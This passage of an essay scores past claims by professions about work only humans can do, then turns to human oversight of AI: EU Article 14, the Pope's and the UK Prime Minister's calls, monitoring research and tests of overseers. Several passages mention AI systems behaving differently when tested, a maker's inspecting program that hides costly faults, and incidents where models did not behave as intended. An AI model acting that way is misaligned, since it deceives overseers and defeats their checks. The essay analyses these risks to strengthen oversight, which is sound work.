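| Lawyers with AI always beat either alone (English managing partner) | 2018–20 | Complementarity | Pending | Held | – | – |
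| A lawyer must answer for work done with AI (American Bar Association) | 2024 | Authority | – | Held | – | – |
| Accountants' core is interpreting information (CPA Vision Project) | 1998 | Capability | Too vague | Held | – | – |
| Diesels need a fireman as second lookout (firemen's union) | 1959 | Complementarity | Held | Failed | Failed | 4 |
| Jets need a third pilot (Air Line Pilots Association) | 1980 | Complementarity | Failed | Failed | Failed | 1 |
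| Airliners need two pilots (same) | 2020s | Complementarity | Pending | Held | Held | – |
| Fully automatic, high-quality translation is impossible (Bar-Hillel) | 1960 | Capability | Failed on his own example | Failed | – | About 60 |
| Quality translation needs a professional (translators' federation) | Late 2010s | Capability | Too vague | Held | Failed | About 5 |
| A person with a good method and a program beats the strongest program (Kasparov) | 2010 | Complementarity | Failed | Failed | – | 7 |

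### Why some kinds of claim last longer

Of the twelve capability claims, four have failed at least in part, four are pending and four are too vague to test. The failed claims date from 1960, 1990, the mid-1990s and 2019, but all failed within about the last ten years. So how long a claim lasted mostly reflects when it was made. By 2010, no program had proved Bar-Hillel wrong in fifty years, but that record would have been almost no help in forecasting the next fifteen.

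The change came from programs that learn from examples, which did best where correct answers had been recorded. Weather services had kept such records, medical journals had published cases with their diagnoses, and international bodies had the same documents in several languages. Empathy has no correct answers to record, but researchers could ask people to rate replies. There are far fewer records of skill at specifying software or posing fruitful questions, which is probably part of why claims about those skills remain unsettled.

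Complementarity claims have failed in four of eight cases, three of them within seven years. A claim can stop being true even if the human gets no worse, as happened in centaur chess. Yet only The Weather Company's meteorologists estimated how long their advantage would last. Their range began in 2025, and that year has passed without a published comparison.

Authority claims failed or held for reasons unrelated to what machines could do. For example, Utah relaxed a rule, and Anthropic listed Claude as an author. All three authority claims in the table are less than three years old, so they are weak evidence of how long such claims last. Solicitors kept their hold on conveyancing for far longer.

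### When the last refuge becomes the next target

A redefinition might also predict automation by showing software developers which tasks customers still pay for and no machine does. Several cases fit this explanation. Developers later built programs to do pharmacists' drug-interaction checks, to give the kind of advice that English law firms had fallen back on, and to choose a doctor's next question. They have also begun work on predicting storm strength, the forecasters' best remaining advantage.

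Other cases don't fit this pattern. The railroads never mechanised the fireman's lookout. Pharmacists' counselling stalled over money long before any program could discuss medicines. In Bar-Hillel's case the opposite happened, and American funding for machine translation largely stopped within a few years of his naming the obstacle.

Even the cases that fit may not show that developers took their targets from professions. A profession tends to name the task just beyond what machines can do at the time, and ordinary progress would reach that task next anyway. This seems the likelier explanation for the law firms, whose partners were talking to academics. It is less clearly right for medicine, because staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took part in the meeting from which the American Medical Association drew its list of physicians' responsibilities. Separating the two explanations would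 require comparing how soon machines took over the named tasks with how soon they took over equally hard tasks that nobody had named.

However, a profession that describes its skill precisely enough for a fair test also gives developers a target. This is a disadvantage for the profession, much as explicit rules were for doctors with rivals.

### Outsiders who drew the same line

Doctors and lawyers have an interest in finding their own work hard to automate. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists had no stake in those occupations but drew similar lines between human and automatable work. How well their lines predicted later automation helps to show how much self-interest influenced where the professions drew theirs.

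In 1951 a group of American psychologists under Paul Fitts, advising on air traffic control, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at speed, force, repetition, calculation and doing several things at once. Engineers used the *Fitts list* for decades to divide work between people and equipment. People have since lost their advantage in most of these abilities. Databases overtook human memory, and machine learning draws general rules from particular cases. The human advantage in improvising has lasted longest, at least in manual work in unfamiliar places. The list compared people with the machines of 1951, and it became a forecast only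 when engineers treated it as permanent.

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, defined a task as *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and *nonroutine* if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make people more productive at nonroutine thinking, such as medical diagnosis, legal writing and persuasion. They expected little change in truck driving and cleaning. Their model accounted well for the past, explaining 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

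The paper has done worse as a forecast, though it was hedged. It stated that nonroutine thinking did not "(yet)" lend itself to computers. A footnote mentions neural networks and other software that reasons from examples, but sets them aside because they had played little part in the computer revolution by then. Such software later took over much of what the main text had classed as human work.

In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, a paper adapted from their book of the previous year, Levy and Murnane (2005) wrote that computers could also apply rules estimated from past cases, such as a formula that predicted from fourteen items on a mortgage application whether the borrower would default. They still excluded tasks whose rules nobody could state in any form "at least today", such as writing a legal brief or turning a truck left across oncoming traffic.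 The title of MIT News' *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write* has no such qualification.

The view that a left turn through traffic was too hard to automate lasted six years. Frey and Osborne (2013) point out in *The Future of Employment* that Google announced its self-driving Toyotas in October 2010. The view was wrong about what computers could do, at least with cars, but most trucks still have human drivers. Computers have since become able to draft legal briefs as well.

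### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne reasoned that, given enough data, machines could learn almost any task that did not require perceiving and handling objects in cluttered places, creative intelligence, or social intelligence. They called these three requirements *bottlenecks*. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on nine measures of the bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to score 702 occupations. They estimated that about 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation.

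Unlike most of the professions, "The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gave a date. It predicted that occupations that depended on the bottlenecks to automation were unlikely to be automated "over the next decade or two", that is, until between 2023 and 2033. It also predicted that legal writing and truck driving would be automated soon, but that persuasion would not. Much legal writing has since been automated, but truck driving is taking longer than predicted.

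The bottlenecks in creative and social work began to weaken at the start of that window. In their 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne accepted that AI might now replace people in many remote social tasks. They kept all three bottlenecks in a narrower form. They expected AI to recombine existing ideas but not make conceptual leaps, long-term relationships to still depend on meeting in person, and machines to stay out of physical work where mistakes are dangerous. The two also suspected that language models were already near their limit. In *Fortune* (2023), a journalist who had read the draft was struck by how well the bottlenecks had persisted.

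Three years after the reappraisal, one of its three narrower claims has held. Meeting in person still requires a person because, as Frey and Osborne put it, language models "don't have bodies". Waymo's safety record refuted the claim about dangerous physical work within two years, at least for driving, and the claim about conceptual leaps failed in mathematics with the proofs of 2026. Much as the professions do, the reappraisal had redrawn the boundary of human work just beyond what machines could do at the time.

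Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, conclude that newer technology has narrowed or eliminated many of the limits from 2013. They also tracked employment in 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. It fell by an average of 3% in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated at high risk and 6% in those at moderate risk, and rose by 8% in those at low risk. The low-risk group did best, as expected, but individual occupations varied widely. Telemarketers, rated at 99% risk, lost half their jobs. The number of fashion models, rated at 98%, more than doubled, although the reappraisal had cited computer-generated models as an early success for the forecast. The number of mathematicians, rated at 5%, fell by 16% before machines could prove any significant results.

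Broady and colleagues don't claim that automation caused these changes. The pandemic falls in the middle of the period, and they had picked occupations where an AI assistant was either very useful or hardly useful at all. The number of interpreter and translator jobs fell by 9%, but employer surveys miss the self-employed, who include many translators. Job numbers over five years are weak evidence about any of these forecasts.

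### What AI experts thought in 2019

Perhaps the economists knew too little about the technology. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, asked 156 specialists in machine learning, robotics and related fields to rate tasks on a scale from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today). They used the 4,599 answers to estimate scores for 2,067 kinds of work activity. The experts were judging the technology of the time, so the survey can't be tested as a forecast, but it records which tasks well-informed people thought could be automated.

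Reasoning and decision-making scored low for automatability, as did coordinating, managing and advising. The occupational group rated safest covered education, law, community service, the arts and the media. Within four years, general-purpose programs were drafting legal documents and producing illustrations on request. The rating for preschool teachers has held up better. They scored 1.71, and nobody has automated their work. Air traffic controllers scored 2.93, close to "mostly automatable", but people still direct the aircraft, presumably because mistakes would be so serious.

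The estimates for activities that the experts had not rated deserve less weight. The best statistical model came within half a point of the experts' combined rating 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for giving every activity the average score. The measured skills in a job therefore explained rather little of the experts' ratings.

### The Susskinds and the appeal to judgement

In *The Future of the Professions*, a lecture based on their 2015 book, Susskind and Susskind (2018) trace many of these lines to the mistaken assumption that a machine must solve problems the way a human expert does, and admit to having made it themselves. In the 1980s Richard Susskind helped build a program that gave legal advice using rules drawn from an expert's explanation of how he solved problems. Chess champions could not explain their play this way, so the builders of such programs thought no machine would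 beat one. Deep Blue did so in 1997 by examining up to 330 million moves a second, while a great player might consider a hundred in a turn.

The Susskinds use the term *AI fallacy* for the mistake of supposing that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. They think professionals commit it when they say that no machine could exercise judgement. The Susskinds ask instead what problem people want judgement to solve, and answer that it is uncertainty, which a machine with far more past cases may handle better. This argument fits diagnosis better than it fits a choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one. The Susskinds themselves doubt that people would want a machine to pass a life sentence or switch off life support, which is a doubt about the machine's authority.

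Their general direction has held up better than the other outsiders' lines, but their forecast would earn no score under the rule above. They expected machines to take over most professional work in "the long run", which *New Technology and Professional Work* (Lester, 2020) puts at up to five decades. Lester objects that they treat professional work as the application of expert knowledge and play down the part that involves values. He also notes that studies of tasks instead of whole occupations put the jobs likely to vanish at around 9%, far below Frey and Osborne's 47%. He expected machines to take over much diagnosis, legal drafting and auditing, and that has held up well. He expected professionals to keep creativity, interpretation in context, decisions about values, and negotiation, which is close to what the professions say themselves and equally hard to test.

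### How much self-interest explains

Outsiders also predicted wrongly, and about much the same tasks, so self-interest can't fully explain the professions' errors. The common error was to mistake the method machines used at the time for a limit on what machines could do. In 2003 that method was explicit rules, and in 2023 it was recombining existing text. Doctors and lawyers who made the same mistake may have been sincere.

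The outsiders also had some personal interest in the answer because, although they had no stake in medicine or law, they were professionals who reasoned for a living. Frey and Osborne rated scientists and software engineers as safe, and the AI experts gave low scores to reasoning and decision-making.

Self-interest probably shows more in how people phrased their claims. The economists named a left turn, a legal brief and a period of a decade or two, which anyone could check, while four of the professions' twelve capability claims were too vague to check. Autor and colleagues wrote "yet" where the English law partner said "ever". With so few cases, this difference may be chance, but it is what one would expect if professionals lose more by being proved wrong than by being unclear.

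A remark in Golden (2016), *Are Profound Changes for the Profession Ahead?*, suggests a better test. Writing to American engineers as director of their national society, Golden passed on the Susskinds' observation that each profession thinks profound change possible in all the others but is sure it "could not happen here". A survey could ask lawyers and doctors to forecast automation in their own and each other's work, then score the forecasts five years later. If each group forecast the other's work more accurately than its own, the difference would be a fair measure of bias.

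### Selection and other objections

Six of the twelve older claims failed, but this doesn't establish a 50% failure rate because the cases were chosen by hand. People remember a claim like Kasparov's because it failed so clearly, and historians tend to overlook dull statements that turned out to be right. The rows also aren't independent, since four come from the American Medical Association and two from the Air Line Pilots Association.

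Another bias works the other way, because occupations that disappeared have left few documents. Frey and Osborne describe the lamplighters, whose first electric lamps each had their own switch. Children could work these on the way to school, until substations began to control the lights. If lamplighters ever published an account of what only a lamplighter could do, it is hard to find. Medicine and law have had journals and associations for centuries because they survived, so a collection that relies on documents will overcount claims that held up on use and jobs. Nobody knows how closely the two biases cancel out.

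It may also be unfair to score these statements as forecasts. A union leader who tells members that they are indispensable is trying to keep the union together, and the board member who called the human clinician "irreplaceable" was introducing a policy. But students choose careers partly on the basis of such statements, and legislators hear them as evidence. Some of the statements also help bring about what they predict, as the American rail unions' case for two-person crews did in 2024. A rating of "held" under use can therefore reflect how well a profession lobbies.

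A sounder count would use a fixed list of professional bodies and a fixed period, such as 2016 to 2020, and include every public statement they made about work that needs a human. One group of readers would mark which statements named a task, without knowing the outcomes, and another would look up whether those tasks were later automated. Most of the documents are online, and a small team could probably finish the work in a few months.

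## What the record implies for human oversight of AI

Lawmakers, religious leaders and AI companies now make claims about AI much like those the professions made about their own work. They expect, or insist, that people will keep watching, approving or stopping the machines. Most of these claims are too recent to judge, but they are of the same kinds as the older ones, and the professions' record gives some idea of which will last.

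### What people are supposed to keep

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of these statements, and it is law. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose applicants or banks choose borrowers. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, overrule it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. She must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

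None of this applies yet. In July the EU postponed the start date for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products that EU safety law already covers to 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists at the Vatican that "certain decisions must never be delegated" (English wording from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He said that people must always keep "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life, liberty and force. This is a claim about authority, and it doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. His reason, given in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), was that a person on a target list risks becoming a mere item of data. But "effective"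 and "informed" also set a standard of competence, which an officer who approved each strike in five seconds would not meet despite having the authority.

A month later the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for an international agreement. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham also warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. He is therefore demanding human control partly because he doubts that it will last by default.

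The companies' statements differ on the future of human oversight. In 2025 OpenAI listed human control among its safety principles and said it wanted people to be able to supervise AI effectively even once it surpasses human abilities. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic reasons that training is still imperfect, so a model could have bad values without anybody knowing. It expects to allow its models more autonomy as trust grows. Like the meteorologists at The Weather Company, it accepts that the arrangement may be temporary, though it gives no date.

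Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisers and showed a random subset a government institute's estimates of how much of each job software could already do. The figures were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Most firms had guessed lower. Respondents who saw the estimates raised their guesses, but by less for advisers and auditors, the jobs at the top of the profession.

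The information did not change firms' hiring plans, and clerks had been hard to find for years even though software could in principle do all their listed tasks. The information did lead firms to expect new work in monitoring compliance and dealing with AI. They seem to have had in mind extra tasks for existing staff more than a new occupation of overseer.

| Who | What people are to keep | Main kind of claim | What it assumes about people |
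|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Understanding, overruling and stopping high-risk systems | Authority | Overseers reduce harm |
| Leo XIV | Decisions on life, freedom and force | Authority | Overseers can be effective and informed |
| UK Prime Minister | Control of AI systems | Authority | People can tell when AI goes wrong |
| OpenAI | Supervision of AI that surpasses human abilities | Complementarity | People with the right tools can judge work they couldn't do |
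| Anthropic | Oversight for the current period | Authority, for a limited time | People can recognise and correct a badly trained model |
| German tax firms | Monitoring compliance, dealing with AI | Complementarity, by implication | Staff will do this better or more cheaply than software |

### The argument from the professions

Someone who had read only the professions' record might argue as follows:

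1. Claims that machines cannot do the human part of a job have tended to fail.
2. Many claims that people must oversee AI are claims of that kind.
3. Nothing relevant sets oversight apart from the other jobs.
4. So many of the claims about oversight will tend to fail as well.

The first premise is only partly right. The professions' claims about what machines couldn't do failed mostly where developers had many past cases with known answers, as in weather forecasting. Claims about skills without a comparable set of cases, such as specifying software, are still unsettled.

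The second premise is false as it stands. Most of the statements in the table are authority claims, which better machines can't refute, but nearly all of them depend on a claim about what people can do. The stated purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If overseers turned out not to reduce those risks, the rule would still be law but would have lost that justification. The premise should therefore be that many oversight claims *depend* on capability claims. With that premise, the argument implies that the reasons for oversight roles will weaken, but not that the roles will disappear.

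Whether oversight is relevantly different from other work depends on the part of oversight in question. An overseer of a lending program has to find the loans it got wrong, and she or somebody else has to decide what counts as wrong. Finding known kinds of error is much like reading scans, and developers don't have to wait for an archive because they can plant errors and record which ones a checker finds. Deciding what counts as an error is closer to specification. A bank may consider a refused loan prudent while the applicant considers it unfair, and a larger archive won't settle which of them is right.

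Overseeing AI also differs from forecasting the weather in a way that makes the outlook worse for people. Better weather models do not make storms harder to forecast, but an AI system becomes harder to check as it improves, because its errors are rarer and its work is more difficult to follow, while the person checking it stays much the same. Unlike a storm, the system may also behave differently when it is being tested.

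So the argument holds only in a narrower form. Machines will probably overtake people at detecting known kinds of fault, as they did with other abilities that professions claimed only humans had, and perhaps sooner. The record gives much less reason to expect machines to take over the choice of what to check for.

### How well overseers do now

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human overseers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by a machine alone, and others required officials to have discretion or to contribute something "meaningful". Green argued from earlier experiments that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He thought the policies could even do harm, because the presence of an overseer makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the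 agency and the vendor blame the overseer when it fails. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit both to public review.

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. Such a low rate could mean that the program was nearly always right, as with the radiologists who stopped rejecting the AI's findings. But that seems unlikely for a program that sorted everyone without a job into three types based on a short interview. The government dropped the system in 2019.

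Later experiments have mostly supported Green. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany AI recommendations about hiring and lending, two uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Participants who received advice from a discriminatory system were as likely to follow it as those who received advice from a system designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which is a problem of motive that better information about the system would not solve.

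In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. If that holds generally, Article 14's provision about awareness of automation bias addresses the wrong problem. Officials may defer to advice of any sort, in which case they would accept a human supervisor's mistaken recommendation just as easily as a faulty program's.

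All these overseers saw each recommendation and had time to consider it. People who oversee the newest AI systems often can't, because the systems act by themselves over many steps. The usual safeguard is a *monitor*, a second program that reviews the system's actions or written reasoning and can block an action before it causes harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before their release, reports that the monitor is now commonly a language model too. It also reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will behave as intended, and that in recent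 incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, they did not.

A person in this arrangement mostly sees what the monitor flags, just as Waymo's remote workers hear about a problem only if the car detects it. If the monitor misses something, that person will usually learn of it from the damage. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor also undermines accountability, because it leaves little basis for holding anyone to account.

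The institute's leaders were blunter in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, the day before he spoke. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The institute also said current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham's first guardrail therefore describes something his own advisers do not think anyone can yet guarantee.

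The gap could widen fastest in AI research itself. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude, supervised by people, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares. Anthropic's figure relies on ratings by its own models, so it is partly a self-assessment, and "led" is a loose word. Even so, it is hard to doubt that AI is doing a growing share of the research.

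As AI leads a larger share of the work, each AI-led piece also gets less human supervision. When AI led 1% of the work, there was one AI-led piece for every 99 led by people. At 26%, there is about one for every three. If the share reached 80%, there would be four AI-led pieces for each human-led one, and the researchers would have to supervise them alongside their own work or hand more of the supervision to other models.

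### An inspector who does not answer to the maker

The evidence so far concerns accuracy, which may be the wrong test. Suppose a company sells towns a program that approves footbridge designs and a second program that inspects the approvals. In a trial, the second program finds 95 of every 100 faults, while the town's own inspector finds 60. Judged by accuracy alone, the town should dismiss its inspector, but then the company's own program would be the only check on the company's approvals.

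But the company built the inspecting program and benefits if its approvals look clean. Suppose four faults a year would be very expensive for the company to admit, and its program never reports them, either by design or because nobody trained it to look for them. The trial won't have revealed this, since the company chose the faults to test. The inspector works for the town and reports whatever she finds. If she has a 60% chance of catching each fault independently, the chance that she misses all four is 0.4 to the fourth power, or about 2.6%. An inspector who caught only 30% would miss all four about 24% of the time. The company doesn't know which faults she will notice, so it has a reason to fix them all.

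This seems to me the best argument for human oversight. An overseer who is much less accurate than the machine can still matter a great deal if her interests differ from its maker's, and the professions' losses to machines on accuracy don't change that. Anthropic's reason for wanting human oversight is similar. If training has given a model bad values, high scores on ordinary tasks would not show that it is safe, and somebody outside the model needs the power to stop it.

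Yet the inspector is useful because of whom she answers to, and that doesn't require her to be human. The town could buy an inspecting program from a rival company or train its own, and the program might find 90 faults in 100, including most of the four. Human inspectors can also lose their independence. Arthur Andersen was earning more from Enron for other services than for auditing it.

Defenders of the human inspector can answer that rival programs may be less independent than they look. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that more capable language models made more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges gave higher marks to models resembling themselves. So the town's second program may miss the same faults as the first, for reasons unrelated to the company's interests. A program also repeats its blind spots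 in every town that uses it, whereas a thousand inspectors have somewhat different ones. That is a reason to keep some people in the work for as long as their mistakes differ from the machines', which a town could measure, but not to have an inspector re-check everything, because as the machine improves, her wrong corrections can more easily outnumber her right ones.

A weaker judge can sometimes learn more from stronger AI models by having them debate. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they had not read, after two AI models that had read them argued for opposite answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. This is encouraging for OpenAI's hope that people can supervise AI that surpasses them. However, the models could quote passages that the judges knew to be genuine, which helps a great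 deal, and a dispute about whether a piece of AI research is safe may have no agreed text to quote.

The inspector also needs to see the designs herself. If she sees only summaries written by the company's program, she is independent in law but not in practice. Burnham's third guardrail, that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, has the same problem. The AI Security Institute does not work for the companies, and its December findings are the kind of unwelcome news an independent inspector should report. But the Prime Minister's Office describes Burnham as asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help. If the institute can inspect only by invitation, it has less power than an inspector with a right of entry.

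### Roles that the law reserves

The law can keep people in oversight roles whatever machines can do. American regulators acted to keep the second member of train crews in 2024, and the law reserved conveyancing for solicitors for most of two centuries. The professions' record alone therefore doesn't show that human overseers will vanish, because lawmakers who want them could require them.

A rule that preserves a human role may not preserve the work that role involved. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how approval can become empty even when everyone does their job properly. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Doubts and conditions can drop out at each step. An engineer's "safe if the temperature stays below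 40 degrees" might reach the executive as "safe". The executive has the authority to approve the decision and must answer for it, but no longer has the information she would need to question it. Hill offers a theory without data, though Peter LoDuca's signature on the brief with the invented cases fits it fairly well.

Outsiders would struggle to tell such an approval from a real one. In November 2025 Canada's government published a register of its AI systems, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined all 409 entries. The register describes what the systems do and who built them, but leaves unclear how much discretion officials have, what training they get and how they handle uncertain results. A citizen could not learn from it whether the official who signs off a system's results ever disagrees with them.

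Competition pushes in the same direction. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every decision, and a real check takes six minutes while a click takes ten seconds. In an eight-hour day, an overseer who checks will approve 80 decisions and one who only clicks will approve 2,880. Both comply with the rule, but a firm whose overseers check pays 36 times as much in labor for each approval. Unless a regulator or an insurer can tell the two kinds of firm apart, the careful firm has to charge more for checks its customers can't see.

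Firms and governments under this pressure can also ask for a weaker rule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14, citing late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. It also softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI into a duty to take measures to support that understanding. The EU therefore loosened its oversight regime before the main part of it had taken effect, although Article 14 was not repealed and companies that use high-risk systems must still choose competent overseers.

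Exceptions to oversight rules can matter as much as delays. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. But the European Commission's text lifts this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Border databases were one of the Pope's two examples of systems that could reduce a person to data. Ordinary oversight still applies there, but the two-person check can be missing where he thought human judgement mattered most.

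The rail rule shows that erosion isn't inevitable, and a better-written rule could make a signature harder to fake, though it would have to require results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for when oversight counts as effective, or for when an overseer recognises her own automation bias. Airports partly address this with scanners that insert images of weapons into pictures of ordinary luggage, which shows managers who is paying attention and gives screeners something to find.

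A bank could do the same by planting a small number of bad loan decisions. If it planted 60 over a year, an overseer able to catch one in 20 would miss them all less than 5% of the time (0.95 to the 60th power is about 4.6%). Regulators could run the test on a few hundred overseers before December 2027, alongside a second program from another supplier. The 1981 task force on flight crews turned down a direct trial of what the third crew member added because pilots and procedures varied too much, but loan decisions are far easier to standardise than in-flight emergencies.

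Such a test can include only kinds of error that somebody has thought of, so it would not measure the overseer's chance of noticing something entirely new. The regulator should choose the errors, because a bank that chose its own would be in the same position as the company with the footbridges.
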